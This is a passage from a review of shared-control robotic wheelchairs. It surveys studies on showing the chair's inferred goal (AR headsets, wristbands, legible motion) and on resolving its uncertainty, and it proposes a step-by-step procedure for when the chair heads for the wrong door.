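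Ten people, with an average age of 24, tried the headset alone, the wristband alone, both together, and an ordinary screen with text alerts. They did four tasks with each setup while also playing a tracking game that they couldn't watch at the same time as the robot. With the headset and wristband together, they spent significantly less time steering than with any other setup. They also scored higher on "teaching efficiency", the robot's final belief in the right goal divided by steering time, though a shorter steering time raises that score by itself. The headset alone did not significantly reduce steering time compared with the screen, and several people found it uncomfortable. Mullen and colleagues suggest that a screen and a wristband together might do about as well. That combination would be easier to fit to a wheelchair, but some wheelchair users have little feeling in their wrists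 and would need the vibration elsewhere.

In one task the robot lost track of the goal halfway through, by design, and people had to teach it again. This resembles a chair that has dropped door A as the goal after a conflict. But the robot was uncertain about the goal by then, and the study did not include a robot that was confident in the wrong goal.

In *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris put a headset on the user of a real powered wheelchair. The chair avoided obstacles but did not infer a destination. Sixteen able-bodied people drove a course four times, all wearing the headset, but only one group saw graphics in it. That group was slower on every run, including the fourth, when the graphics were off.

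The graphics included a green arrow for the joystick command and a red one for the corrected command, so any difference between the arrows showed a disagreement. Many people misunderstood them, and some asked whether they were supposed to make the green arrow match the red one. A user who did that would be replacing their own command with the chair's. On average, the arrows scored 3.1 out of 5, the projected path 2.4 and a rear-view picture 4.1. The path may have scored low because it appeared on the floor, which was often outside the headset's narrow view. When the chair is heading for the wrong destination, a message on a screen such as "Going to the far door" may be more useful than any arrow.

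### Motion that gives the guess away

The chair could also show its guess by the way it moves. *Legible Shared Autonomy*, from June 2026, tests this in a simulation and on a six-jointed robot arm, not on a wheelchair. For each possible motion, the software calculates

legibility = log(probability of the motion if the user wanted the inferred goal) − log(its probability under the most similar alternative)

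It then picks the motion with the best combined score for legibility and progress. Suppose that driving straight ahead has a probability of 0.30 for someone who wants door A and 0.28 for someone who wants door B. Its legibility is only 0.07, using natural logarithms. Drifting towards the right-hand wall, away from B, might have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, giving a legibility of 1.39. A chair that drifted right would reach A slightly later, but a user who wanted B could notice the mistake several metres before the door.

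In the simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets, and the program paused halfway to ask them which target it had inferred.

| | Ordinary assistance | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Thought the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Rating for collaboration, out of 10 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

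With two targets, 54 per cent is hardly better than guessing. Some participants found the high setting too assertive, so more legibility isn't always better. On the real arm, 15 people used 27 per cent less control effort with legible motion, but the task took 12 per cent longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9).

The study did not directly test confident wrong guesses, and it warns that legible motion could make them harder to ignore. Its rule for sharing control would make this worse on a wheelchair. The user's share starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.2 as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to its goal, so the assistance weight rises from 0.4 to 0.8. At full confidence, the assistance weight passes 0.5 when the remaining distance is about 62 per cent of the workspace's size, and after that a full opposing push can't stop the machine. If the user lets go of the controls, the robot takes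 over completely, so a wheelchair user who saw the drift towards A and let go in alarm would be driven to A. Legible motion is a reasonable way to announce a guess, but the chair should do so while the user can still overrule it, and letting go should stop the chair.

The drift can also mislead, since a chair may move right only to avoid somebody on the left. It can only distinguish between goals on the list, so if a user wants the toilet and it isn't listed, the drift shows them that the chair is wrong but gives them no way to correct it.

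### Getting a more informative push

Some of a user's movements reveal more about their goal than others. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) applied this idea to a robot arm with six directions of movement. A joystick or a set of head switches can control only one or a few of these at a time, so users have to switch between control modes. When a user pressed a help button, the software predicted how its estimate of the user's goal would change if the user moved in each direction, and selected the mode whose movements would best distinguish between the possible goals.

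Eight people tried it. With the head switches, they pressed significantly fewer buttons than when they did all the switching themselves. With the joystick, the presses needed to request help offset that reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. People succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the feature available and 94 of 96 without it. Only half found it user-friendly. Each request took about 2 to 2.5 seconds to process, and some people asked for a mode and then immediately switched out of it. Gopinath and Argall suspect those people didn't understand how their movements would help the robot.

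A joystick-driven wheelchair has no such modes, but the place where it stops can serve the same purpose. A forward push three metres before door B is consistent with either door. If the chair pauses beside B, a push to the left and a push forward indicate different doors, so the user answers by continuing to drive.

The chair can also probe, which means making a small movement and detecting how the user reacts. Horiguchi and Sawaragi discuss this in *Effects of probing behaviors to adapt machine autonomy in shared control systems* (2005). The simulated robot in Horiguchi's thesis of the same year used probing and adjusted its help to the operator's resistance. Its probes were mostly strong interventions, which Horiguchi acknowledged might confuse the operator.

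A gentler version for the corridor would remove the pull towards A, turn the chair slightly towards B and see whether the user relaxes or steers back. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of users who want B would relax, but only 20 per cent of those who want A. If the initial estimate is 60/40 in favour of A, one relaxed response cuts the probability of A to 27 per cent. A tired or passive user might relax whichever way the chair turned, but the probe may still suit people who can't answer a question, because it needs no words.

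### A procedure for the corridor

The following procedure combines the studies and calculations in the preceding sections. It begins when the conflict detector raises an alarm near door B.

1. Urgency: the chair removes the pull towards A at once and keeps the safeguard layer on. If it would pass B or enter a tight space before finishing the next steps, it also comes to a gentle stop.
2. Ability to drive unaided: if the user can drive safely at this spot, the chair hands back control. It doesn't need to know the goal unless the user wants help again.
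3. Clarity of the new estimate: if the user does need help, the chair works out the goal again, starting from equal probabilities. If the chance of error is below the asking threshold and the pushes fit the leading goal well, it announces that goal and starts towards it slowly, stopping if the user objects.
4. Ability to answer: if the estimate is unclear, the chair asks one question, with "neither" among the answers. If the user can't answer or doesn't, it tries a gentle probe or helps the user through whichever opening they push towards. If that fails, it waits in a safe place and calls a carer.

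The second step comes before the third because a capable driver can reach B before the software can choose between A and B. The question comes late because more steering may resolve the uncertainty faster than asking. Suppose the push that set off the alarm lasted about a second and counts as one independent sample, twice as likely under B as under A. The probability of B is then 67 per cent, and the 33 per cent chance of error is enough to justify asking. But if the user keeps pushing left for one more second, the probability of B rises to 80 per cent and the chair can act, after one second instead of the five that asking would take. If the push stops or wavers, the chair should ask.

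At door B, a user with good joystick control would get control back. A user with a strong tremor and clear speech would probably be asked the question, because shaky pushes leave the estimate unclear. For in-patient 17 in Rome, who had severe cognitive impairment, the procedure would skip the question and give local help through the doorway.

Researchers have tested parts of this sequence on wheelchairs, but they have apparently never tested all of it, or used a chair that was deliberately set to head for the wrong room.

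| Part of the procedure | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Giving way after a conflict alarm | Wheelchair driving simulator, with a hidden obstacle (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| User drives with the safeguard layer on | Real wheelchair, four wheelchair users (Loke and colleagues) |
| Acting on an uncertain goal estimate | Real wheelchair, eight users, no separate result for wrong goals (Ghorbel and colleagues) |
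| Asking about the destination | Wheelchair dialogue program, four users, before the trip (Doshi and Roy) |
| Announcing the inferred goal | Robot arms; on a real wheelchair, only path and steering displays (Zolotas and colleagues) |
| Probing | Simulated mobile robot, main result from one operator (Horiguchi) |
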